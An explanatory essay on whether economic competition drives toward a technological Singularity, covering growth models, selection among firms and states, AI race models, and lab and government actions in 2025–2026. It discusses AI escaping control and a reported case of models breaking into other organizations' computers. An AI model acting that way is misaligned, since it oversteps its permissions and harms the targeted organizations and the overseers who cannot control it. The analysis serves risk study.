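# Does economic evolution lead toward a technological Singularity or toward other futures?

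## What is a Singularity, and what other futures are there?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes far faster than before. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam introduced the term in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating toward some "essential singularity" in human history. They were discussing ordinary technological progress, and thinking machines became part of the idea later. Much of the current debate is about economics. Firms and states compete, and those that grow faster gain ground on the rest. Some writers hold that this process pushes society toward self-improving machines, whether or not anyone wants them. Others look at the same competition and expect steady growth, stagnation, deliberate restraint, or a slow loss of human influence.

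### Good, Vinge and the economists

Most later accounts of the Singularity derive from one passage in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

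"Unquestionably" is the weak step. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) pointed out in *The Future of Humanity* that people make the easiest improvements first. Each generation of machines is smarter than the last but faces a harder problem, and intelligence takes off only if it grows faster than the difficulty does. The feedback loop exists either way, so it is very little evidence that intelligence will take off.

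Researchers disagree about what "intelligence explosion" should mean. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it for an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that packs years of advances into months or less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve it for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" when AI systems alone are enough to speed up AI progress, with no growth in researchers or chips. Chan and colleagues' looser definition is the usual one. A software intelligence explosion is one that happens with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. The formal definition in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also requires the growth rate to keep rising as the technology improves,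 which rules out a temporary spurt.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) emphasized that something smarter than people would be driving events, whether it came from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or improved human biology. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and Vinge expected superhuman minds to outpace humans in a similar way. Existing models of the world would then stop working. Without superhuman intelligence, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Vinge would have been surprised to see the event before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

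Economists tend to define a Singularity by its effect on output. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, described it as a boundary after which rapid gains in computing make economic growth accelerate sharply. Whether the economy crosses it depends on how easily information can replace other inputs in production and other goods in consumption. Nordhaus noted, for example, that consumers cannot eat electronic output. Growth rises, perhaps enormously, if information is a good substitute for labor, energy and materials, but if it is a poor one, even free computing eventually stops raising growth.

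### Constant growth rates and rising ones

Growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. An economy that grows 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, one that grows 3% in about 23, and one that grows 30% in a little over two and a half. The 30% rate is a common benchmark. In 2021 Tom Davidson, who models AI and growth, defined growth in world output as explosive when it exceeds 30% a year, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reports that definition. Bostrom, in a shorter essay also titled *The Future of Humanity*, put average world growth over the previous three decades at about 3%.

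Any constant growth rate, whether 2% or 30%, gives exponential growth, and the doubling time never changes. Growth is hyperbolic when the rate rises with the size of the economy, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose two economies start at size 1 and double in the first 20 years. One grows exponentially, while the other's growth rate at any moment is 2.5% times its current size. If Y is the second economy's size after t years, then dY/dt = Y²/40, so Y = 40/(40 − t).

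| Size of the economy | Exponential: year reached | Exponential: growth rate then | Hyperbolic: year reached | Hyperbolic: growth rate then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5% | 20 | 5% |
| 4 | 40 | 3.5% | 30 | 10% |
| 8 | 60 | 3.5% | 35 | 20% |
| 16 | 80 | 3.5% | 37.5 | 40% |
| 32 | 100 | 3.5% | 38.75 | 80% |
| 1,024 | 200 | 3.5% | 39.96 | 2,560% |

The hyperbolic economy starts out as the slower of the two, but its doubling times of 20, 10, 5, 2.5 years and so on add up to only 40 years. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit before year 40, and the model cannot continue past that date, which is its finite-time singularity. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI version of this sum. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of research work, and computers as capable as humans take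 over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and the whole series takes four years.

Growth models can produce this curve from fairly ordinary assumptions. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), once machines can do enough of both production and research, a growing capital stock speeds up research, better technology raises output, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. Nobody expects output to literally become infinite. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call it physically impossible, and Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent it. The usual interpretation is that the equation stops applying at that date. Hutter adds that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that a process that reached those limits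 would still have transformed the world.

The curves are harder to tell apart in real data than the table suggests. Both economies have size 2 at year 20, so someone with observations from only years 0 and 20 could not tell which was which. There is also an intermediate case, in which growth rates rise without bound but output stays finite at every date. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that Nordhaus's tests do not distinguish this case from a finite-time singularity.

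### Fast AI without a fast economy, and the reverse

Cunningham and colleagues model a case where an intelligence explosion happens without an economic speed-up, although people often talk about the two as one event. They split AI capability into a narrow part, useful for improving AI algorithms, and a broad part, useful for producing everything else. Better algorithms make the system better at finding algorithms, but broad capability does not feed back into this loop. Algorithmic progress could then accelerate for years while national output carried on much as before, for example because practical work needs data that better algorithms do not supply. They concede that the clean split is a strong simplification. In a more realistic version, AI advances fastest where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and coding, and some of the gains carry over to other work. Chan and colleagues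 go further and allow that even AI superhuman at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, specialized materials need supply chains, and developers must satisfy regulators.

Economic growth can speed up without an intelligence explosion, as it did in the Industrial Revolution, which involved no thinking machines. Hutter quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and doubles about every 15 years in the industrial era.

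Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect AI to repeat the pattern. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Horsepower grew along with transport, finance, cities and farm output, and together they produced the acceleration. On this view, explosive growth comes from AI doing ordinary work throughout the economy. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* supports this view with an argument about timing: research jobs require so many skills besides reasoning that AI able to do all of them could do most other jobs too. Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and Patel has invested in it, which is a reason to check the argument. The timing claim seems to be its weakest part, because AI research is digital and has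 unusually clear measures of success. Chan and colleagues think AI may well automate AI research before most other work.

### The rival futures

Bostrom sorted the long-run possibilities into four families.

An estimated 99.9% of all species that ever lived are extinct, and Bostrom thought the largest risks to humans now come from human activity. In recurrent collapse, civilization repeatedly falls and rebuilds. This requires an unusual cause, strong enough to bring down every advanced civilization but too weak to wipe out the species. The pattern is also unstable over long periods, since each cycle has some chance of ending in extinction or of civilization advancing beyond the level at which it collapses.

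A plateau is a permanent leveling-off not far above present technology. Vinge described one in 1993 that would follow if machine minds proved infeasible. Hardware would stop improving because nobody could automate the design work, and people would get a golden age that was also the end of progress. Bostrom considered a plateau unlikely. Physical law does not seem to require one, and difficulty would only delay development. The remaining possibility is that people choose to stop, but they would have to do so everywhere, including in every underground movement, and keep to the decision for tens of thousands of years. The surveillance or mind control needed to enforce it might itself change the human condition beyond recognition.

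Posthumanity, the remaining family of futures, is a level of technology or wealth at which the human condition has changed radically. Bostrom described a slow route and a sudden route to it, and only the sudden one is a Singularity.

The scheme covers thousands of years, but most of the argument about economic competition concerns the next few decades. On that shorter timescale, other futures need separate categories.

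- **Steady growth.** Output per person goes on rising by about 2% a year, roughly the long-run American pace, which multiplies it by seven in a century. Nordhaus notes that the workhorse models of economics simply assume steady growth. On Bostrom's scale this is no plateau. It is the slow climb.
- **Chosen restraint.** Societies decide to delay, abandon or never build a technology that offers a real advantage. Bostrom's demand that relinquishment be global and permanent applies to a plateau. A delay of ten years needs far less.
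- **Automation without an explosion.** Machines take over nearly all work, and growth settles at a high but constant rate. Growiec and Prettner expect output growth to rise toward the pace at which computing power accumulates, historically 20–30% a year, which means a doubling every 2.6 to 3.8 years. They call this a technological singularity, because the economy would no longer need human input. The curve is still exponential.

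Under almost any of these growth paths, people could also lose influence over firms and governments step by step, which is called gradual disempowerment.

### How an economy evolves

No one is in charge of choosing among these futures, so some writers use evolution to explain what determines the outcome. Economic evolution needs variation, selection and retention. The standard source is Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). The book describes firms as following routines, meaning settled ways of producing, hiring, pricing and doing research, rather than calculating the best possible plan. Routines differ between firms, and firms search for new ones, especially when profits disappoint (variation). Profitable firms expand and unprofitable ones shrink, so the routines of profitable firms cover a growing share of the industry (selection). Routines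 persist because they are built into a firm's habits, equipment and staff (retention). Unlike genes, routines can also spread when one firm deliberately copies another, and managers can improve them by thinking.

What spreads through this process need not be good for anyone. Bostrom's shorter essay gives the non-commercial example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control. Many members leave, yet the group has kept growing because the average Hutterite woman has nine children. A custom that produces more people who follow it will become more common, whatever outsiders think of it.

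Bostrom applies the same reasoning to whole societies. In the past, when one country adopted policies that stopped its growth, others kept growing and eventually gained enough advantage to invade it or force it to reform. But a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top, could stop growing and survive because it has no outside competitor. Growiec and Prettner describe a similar pressure on firms. A company that wants to keep people in charge of its decisions may have to give that up once rivals hand theirs to faster and cheaper AI.

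### More likely, inevitable, or good

Arguments that competition leads to a Singularity can easily confuse three claims that need different evidence: that economic forces make a Singularity more likely, that they make it inevitable, and that they make it good.

The claim about likelihood is the most modest. It holds only if competition draws money and talent into automating AI research, and if that research responds strongly enough. Both conditions can be measured, at least roughly. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-unit gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents launched is around 9%, and there are signs that it has been rising. If it stayed at 9% despite ever larger budgets,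 that would count against the claim.

Vinge claimed that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that progress would continue even if governments understood the threat and feared it, because every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. Since this claim covers every possible path, even many cases where competition won cannot establish it, while one lasting renunciation of a comparably useful technology would seriously weaken it. Hutter is more careful and says that market forces are very difficult, but not impossible, to resist. Chan and colleagues urge governments to find ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, which would have little point if its course were already fixed. Vinge also allowed that people have some influence, comparing them to someone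 who sets off an avalanche and can choose where it starts.

Growth statistics cannot show whether a Singularity would be good, because that depends on who controls the machines, who receives the output, and what one values. Bostrom avoids calling technological development "progress" because more capability need not make things better. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge believed the Singularity was coming and thought the aftermath could be "pretty bad", possibly including human extinction.

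Growiec and Prettner quantify the gap between what competition produces and what people would choose. In their model, a benevolent planner weighs the wealth that advanced AI could bring against the risk of extinction. With realistic aversion to risk, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the danger, and might prefer never to build the technology if the danger cannot be eliminated. This conclusion changes only if extra wealth can keep raising well-being without limit. Firms in their account nevertheless hand over control to AI because their rivals do.

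## Why would competition push firms and states toward superhuman AI?

Economic selection is the process by which faster-growing firms gain market share from slower ones, whatever anyone intends. Managers who hand decisions to AI only because their rivals have done so are responding to it. The pressure on them depends on how much faster the winners grow. Reshaping an industry takes centuries if that advantage is small and about a decade if it is very large.

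### How faster growth takes over a market

In *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process* (1994), the economist Stanley Metcalfe treated an industry as a population of competing firms and modeled their market shares with an equation from evolutionary biology. If a firm has share s and grows at rate g, while the industry grows at rate G, then ds/dt = s(g − G). The firm gains share when it grows faster than the industry and loses share when it grows more slowly, so it can expand every year and still lose almost all of its share.

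Suppose a group of firms starts with 1% of a market and grows faster than the rest by a constant margin d per year. The rest of the market starts out 99 times as large as the group, and that ratio shrinks exponentially at rate d. The two are equal in size when e^(dt) = 99, which happens after about 4.6/d years.

| Growth advantage (percentage points a year) | Years to reach 10% of the market | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 99% |
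|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 230 | 460 |
| 7 | 34 | 66 | 131 |
| 50 | 5 | 9 | 18 |

Whether competition forces firms to adopt AI depends on the size of the advantage it gives them. With a two-point advantage, the group gains only about 0.02 percentage points of market share in its first year, which is easy to miss. A firm whose rivals use AI to grow two points faster can ignore them for a generation. If they grow 50 points faster, it has about five years before they hold a tenth of the market, and its lenders and shareholders will probably lose patience sooner.

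Selection also raises the growth rate of the industry as a whole. Metcalfe generalized a theorem about natural selection by the biologist R. A. Fisher. In its simplest economic form, the average growth rate rises each year by the variance of growth rates across firms. When the group with the 50-point advantage holds half the market, the average rises by about six percentage points a year, even though no firm changes its own growth rate. With a two-point advantage, the average rises by only 0.01 points a year.

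This acceleration is limited because the average growth rate can never exceed that of the fastest-growing firms. Once those firms hold nearly the whole market, there is no variety left to select from and the acceleration ends. Selection therefore cannot produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, unless someone keeps inventing faster ways to grow.

Economists have tried to measure how much selection contributes to ordinary progress. They split productivity growth into improvement inside existing firms and selection, which shifts output between firms as some grow, shrink, open or close. Metcalfe and Ramlogan (2006), in *Creative Destruction and the Measurement of Productivity Change*, found that estimates vary widely. In a study of 35,000 Canadian factories, one accounting method attributed around 30% of productivity growth between 1979 and 1999 to improvement inside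 factories, while another method attributed about 70% to it using the same data. Selection plays a substantial role under both methods, but economists have no single reliable estimate of its size.

### What selection needs, and what it rewards

Selection among firms depends on lasting differences in their growth rates. Suppose rivals copy the fast group's methods after two years, and everyone then grows at the same rate. Even with a growth advantage of 50 percentage points a year until then, the group would have gone from 1% of the market to less than 3%, but all its rivals would now use its methods. Copying protects the rival firms and spreads the methods faster than growth alone could, and this spread is what matters for the direction of technology.

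For growth to spread a practice, a firm's new offices and staff also have to work the way the old ones did, and the environment has to keep rewarding the same practice for long enough. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2014), in *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow*, warn that real industries seldom meet these conditions. Customers, workers and lenders may each favor different kinds of firm, and what they favor changes. A process that needs nine stable years might therefore finish, but one that needs 230 almost never will.

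Good performance does not guarantee growth. The owners of a profitable firm may prefer to take the money out, or the firm may have to offer higher wages to attract staff as it expands. Holm and colleagues draw a warning from animal breeding, where selecting for one trait often brings unwanted traits that occur with it. If the AI labs that test least also release first, customers who pay for early access will make minimal testing more common without asking for it. A trait that helps firms grow may also fail to spread because it occurs with one that holds them back.

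Selection favors growth, so it favors intelligence only where intelligence helps a firm or state grow. A parking garage beside a stadium can do well without much of it. A company that wants AI to answer billing questions needs it to be cheap and reliable, and gains little if it can also do physics. Superhuman ability is worth most where the reward depends on beating someone else, and war is the clearest case. A trading firm or a drug company racing for a patent can take the whole prize by being slightly better than its best rival, so the ability needed to win keeps rising. AI research is probably another such field, since better AI researchers help a lab build a better successor.

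### Competition between states

The political scientist Allan Dafoe's theory of technology, military–economic adaptationism, holds that economic and military competition limits societies to a narrow range of technologies and accompanying institutions. Under this theory, a society that rejects a technology that makes its neighbors richer or better armed must eventually adopt it, become less important, or lose its independence. Bostrom describes the same pressure when he notes that growing countries used to invade or reform stagnant ones.

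Dafoe argues that the strength of competitive pressure depends on scale. Inside a company, the head office can keep a loss-making division alive for years. A government can protect an industry with subsidies or ban a profitable product. These choices override selection because the head office and the government have authority over the competitors, but no one has such authority over states, short of a singleton.

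Small differences in growth also compound over time. If two countries start out equal and one grows one percentage point faster each year, it is about 11% larger after ten years and 2.7 times as large after a hundred. A country can put other preferences ahead of growth for a decade or two without falling far behind, but over a century the gap becomes very large, and over several centuries even quite small inefficiencies can determine which countries survive.

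Historical accidents are also harder to see at large scales. Engineers and politicians in the nineteenth century chose different railway gauges for local reasons, and a historian of any one line will find that personalities and bargains shaped it. But every major power built railways. Countries without them paid more to move goods and took longer to move troops.

This largely settles an old dispute between technological determinists, who hold that technology follows a path people's choices hardly alter, and constructivists, who hold that social groups shape technology to suit their interests and beliefs. Constructivists usually study one invention over a few years, where choice is easy to see, while determinists look at whole civilizations over centuries, where competition has had time to affect the outcome. Both can be right at their own scale. Dafoe treats the two views as special cases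 of a broader theory in which societies produce many technologies and arrangements, and some are selected over others. War or trade may drive that selection, but where competition is weak, politics or taste may do so instead.

The theory seems weaker for the present than for the past. Only about 200 states exist, and conquest has become rare. A state with nuclear weapons can fall far behind economically before anyone dares to invade it. Selection among states now works mostly through fear and imitation, and fear depends on leaders' beliefs about a technology, which may be wrong. Dafoe's mechanism is also strongest over centuries, while the argument about superhuman AI concerns years or decades. The mechanism applies over so short a period only if AI's advantage is closer to the bottom row of the table above than to the top.

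### Investing in a company that might cause a Singularity

James Miller, an economist at Smith College, asked whether the danger of building an AI with general human-level intelligence would deter investors. His paper *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012) describes three possible outcomes for a firm that tries. It may fail and lose its investors' money. It may succeed and make them very rich. Or its AI may improve itself so quickly that money loses all value, because everyone is dead, because nothing is scarce, or because whoever is then in charge ignores who used to own what.

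Miller's investors are self-interested, and each is too small to affect what the firm does. They choose between its shares and a safe government bond. If money loses its value, both are worthless, so that possibility doesn't affect their choice.

An investor can put $100 into a share that pays $300 if the firm succeeds and nothing if it fails, or into a bond that pays back $100. If success and failure each have a 50% chance, the share beats the bond by $50 on average. If, as Miller supposes, success and failure each have a 1% chance and the end of money has a 98% chance, the share still beats the bond by $1 on average, so the investor still chooses the share.

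More danger can even turn a bad investment into a good one. With a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance of failure, the same share does worse than the bond by $70 on average. If the firm switches to a plan that turns most of those failures into human extinction, so that success and failure each have a 10% chance and extinction has 80%, the share beats the bond by $10. In an interview, MIRI's *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, Miller compared this to betting that an asteroid will miss the Earth. You should be willing to bet everything, because if you lose, nobody will be around to collect. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research group concerned with risks from advanced AI.)

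The same reasoning can give a firm a motive to avoid safety work. Suppose a successful firm can either earn profits or start an intelligence explosion. If its methods would make the explosion wonderful for everyone, nobody will believe its promise to choose profits, since even its own investors would prefer utopia. If the explosion would kill everyone, the promise is credible. A firm that needs money might therefore avoid the safer methods, making any explosion it started by accident more likely to end badly.

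Luke Muehlhauser, who conducted the interview, objected that investors who do not want to die can refuse to invest. Miller replied with a story about a mine that contains a precious metal and perhaps a monster that would destroy civilization. If you refuse to invest, someone who does not believe in monsters will take your place, and if this mine never opens, another will. You bear the danger either way, so you might as well have a share of the metal. Most investors add almost no risk with their own money, even though the risk that all of them create together may be enormous. Economists call this a negative externality, and pollution is the usual example.

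A better objection is that people can spend their money now instead of buying shares or bonds. Someone who thinks there is a 98% chance that money will be worthless in five years has little reason to save, so a widely expected Singularity could make it harder for every firm to raise money, including the one causing it. According to Hanson's *Miller's Singularity Rising*, Miller made a similar point in a later book, that development might slow just before an expected explosion if investors think people who did not invest will gain or lose just as much as they will. So these incentives favor dangerous projects over safe ones, but they do not necessarily increase investment overall.

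In Miller's model, competition makes each firm less careful. Nobody knows in advance how powerful an AI must be to be useful, or how powerful it can be before it escapes control. Suppose a firm thinks it equally likely that AI is easy to build and hard to control, or hard to build and easy to control. If AI is easy to build, there is a 90% chance that a rival will destroy the world whatever this firm does. If AI is hard to build, the chance is 10%. The firm's own decision matters only if its rivals don't destroy the world, and in 90% of those cases AI is hard to build. So the firm plans for that case and makes its AI more powerful. The other firms reason the same way, which makes destruction even more likely if AI is easy to build and gives every firm more reason to plan for AI being hard to build.

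When several firms succeed, they have to share the profits. This makes success less valuable, and so less worth a risk, but it also gives firms another reason to plan for the case in which few rivals succeed. By contrast, if the American and Chinese militaries both tried to build superhuman AI, and each would suffer badly if only the other succeeded, both would take more risk.

In a published comment, Hanson accepts Miller's logic but rejects his premises. Miller imagines one public company building an entire AI system in a single project, and succeeding so fast that nobody can react. Hanson considers this very unlikely. He expects each firm to compete with several others to supply one small part, with each innovation making that part slightly better. He also thinks a private firm is more likely than a public one to attempt an ambitious AI project. A controlling shareholder runs 83% of private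 American firms, and such an owner would care about outcomes in which money is worthless.

Miller conceded to MIRI that an intelligence explosion would be a sharp break with the whole history of technology, and that his analysis "does become worthless" for anyone who sufficiently discounts the possibility. He still thought the chance was significant, because an AI that can read and test its own code could keep finding improvements that its previous version had missed.

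The AI industry now has several competitors, as in Hanson's picture, but each leading lab builds whole general-purpose systems rather than small parts of one. The industry's financing has come to look more like Miller's picture. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a Reuters report on the leaked prospectus for the stock-market listing of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

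OpenAI delayed its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which is roughly the course that Hanson's argument supports. But it was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. That would buy them around 2% of the company, so they would have no more control over its decisions than the small shareholders in Miller's model. It is unclear whether any of them think like those shareholders, and many may not believe the warnings.

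### Racing when safety costs time

Miller's firms take risks partly because they expect their rivals to. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, isolates that effect in a simpler model, where n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ, then picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

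A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning a race it would otherwise have lost adds s × e to its expected payoff, because the rival's AI would also have worked with probability s. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and the added risk in those races lowers its expected payoff by x/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(e × n), or at complete safety if that value is more than 1.

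The model also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the danger. Surprisingly, so does knowledge of capabilities. A team that learns it is weak takes risks to catch up. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader is careful only in proportion to its lead, so it becomes reckless when a rival is close behind. AI companies publish benchmark scores with their new models, which probably puts them closest to the case where everyone knows all the capabilities.

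The danger also depends heavily on μ, which measures how much skill matters. When μ is near 0, cutting corners decides the race and no team takes any precautions. When μ is 2, two completely hostile teams that know nothing about their abilities choose complete safety. Adding teams can even reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams take the most risks and are less likely to win in a bigger field.

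The percentages depend entirely on the model's setup, in which teams run a single race and trade safety directly for speed. In practice, some safety work may improve a product and help a company win. Teams in the model also cannot respond to warning signs during the race.

People seem to behave somewhat like the teams. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that accumulated risk. Their unsafe choices depended more on the state of the race than on the level of risk or how cautious they were in general. The stakes in a laboratory game are tiny compared with those of a real AI company, but the result gives some reason to doubt that more frightening risk estimates will be enough to slow a race down.

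In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the race over time, with three labs each deciding what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time. The lab that finishes first is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

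A lab in this position has two bad reasons to hurry. It wants the prize, and it counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, because the other two labs bear the rest. By Gan's calculation, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the total hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. If one rule set the pace for all three labs, a cut of 0.25 points would justify the month.

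| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If a single lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals drop only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as if the rule bound all three labs. A company might therefore sincerely believe the race is too fast and still not slow down alone.

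The top row of the table is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the prize until racing labs behaved that way. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, this adjustment no longer works, and a race isn't needed to explain why labs hurry. Impatience and disregard for the danger to others would make them go at least that fast even with no prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, but not for a race at full speed, where the danger should be higher.

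### What companies and governments did in 2025 and 2026

If these models are roughly right, we would expect company leaders to call the race dangerous, ask for a rule that binds everyone, and keep racing until they get one. Their behavior over the past two years looks a lot like that.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The new version allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The conditions included a public acknowledgment and a judgment that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Even so, the provision resembles the step in Armstrong and colleagues' model where each team lowers its precautions a little because the others have.

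Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), went further the next year in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and that companies must improve AI more slowly. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that two competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favorably. Kathy Gibson reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) that the idea was gaining support.

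Just over two weeks later, on September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits, and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in the model, because every lab gains as much from hurrying as before. More safety work could still help. If every lab used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, although the labs would cancel part of the benefit by racing faster.

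OpenAI fit the pattern that same day by announcing a range of products meant to make AI more capable and independent. Basu relays a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company. Some months later, its models started breaking into other organizations' computers. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". In November he proposed principles for legislation, which would bind competitors as well as Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

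Amodei's call for everyone to slow down may also reflect self-interest. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning when he made it, and a slowdown can suit whoever is in front. Karpf still accepts that commercial incentives make the risks worse, which is why he does not want the industry to regulate itself. The companies might also hurry even if they had no rivals. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that belief is a reason to move fast regardless of market share. If a lab slowed down as its lead grew and sped up again as a rival came close, that would be good evidence that competition sets the pace. Public statements cannot show this, and I know of no study that has measured it.

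Governments face the same incentives on a larger scale. In July 2025 the White House titled its AI strategy *Winning the Race*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. It warns that officials who consider lagging behind a rival unacceptable could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's terms, such officials have an enmity close to 1.

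Miller doubted in 2012 that governments could fix the problem. He argued that strict national rules would put a country at an economic and military disadvantage, that no world body can impose rules on everyone, and that climate change had already shown how hard it is for states to agree on limits. Events in autumn 2026 gave some support to this view. Three days after the accord, The Star (2026) reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety despite Xi summit progress* that the president had turned down cooperation with China, the country American officials most often cite as the reason to hurry.

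## Does the history of economic growth point to a Singularity?

Selection alone cannot keep growth accelerating, so someone has to keep finding faster ways to grow. People have done this on a very large scale at least twice, with farming and then with industry. Robin Hanson sees history as long periods of steady growth separated by rare jumps in the growth rate, and asks whether another jump is coming. Other researchers have fitted hyperbolic curves, on which the growth rate keeps rising, and one of these curves reaches infinity on November 13, 2026.

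### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson divides human history into three growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly constant pace. He described them for general readers in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008).

Hanson used population as a stand-in for output in the foraging era. Most people lived near subsistence, so economic growth increased the population rather than income per person. Two million years ago our ancestors numbered about 10,000, and when farming began they numbered about 4 million. That 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, or one about every 230,000 years, which Hanson rounds to 250,000.

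| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold | 10 |

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) contains the statistical work behind these figures. Hanson fitted combinations of exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years, most of them from the economic historian Brad DeLong. In his preferred version, farming took over quickly because it competed with foraging for the same land and labor, while industry took over slowly because it complemented farming. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm equipment.

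Hanson's simplest explanation for why faster growth did not start earlier is that a new growth mode requires an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology. If so, nothing special needs to happen just before a jump, and people in the old mode may see little sign of the next one.

### From two transitions to a forecast

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next transition will resemble the last two, so that growth speeds up between 60- and 250-fold. The economy's doubling time would then fall from 15 years, or about 780 weeks, to between about three and 13 weeks. The economy would grow 16-fold in a year if it doubled every 13 weeks, and about 100,000-fold if it doubled about every three weeks.

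The magazine article gives a shorter range, "somewhere from a week to a month", which roughly follows from Hanson's earlier paper but not from a 15-year doubling time. The paper's preferred fit puts the industrial mode's doubling time at 6.3 years, and dividing that by the same factors gives 1.3 to 5.5 weeks.

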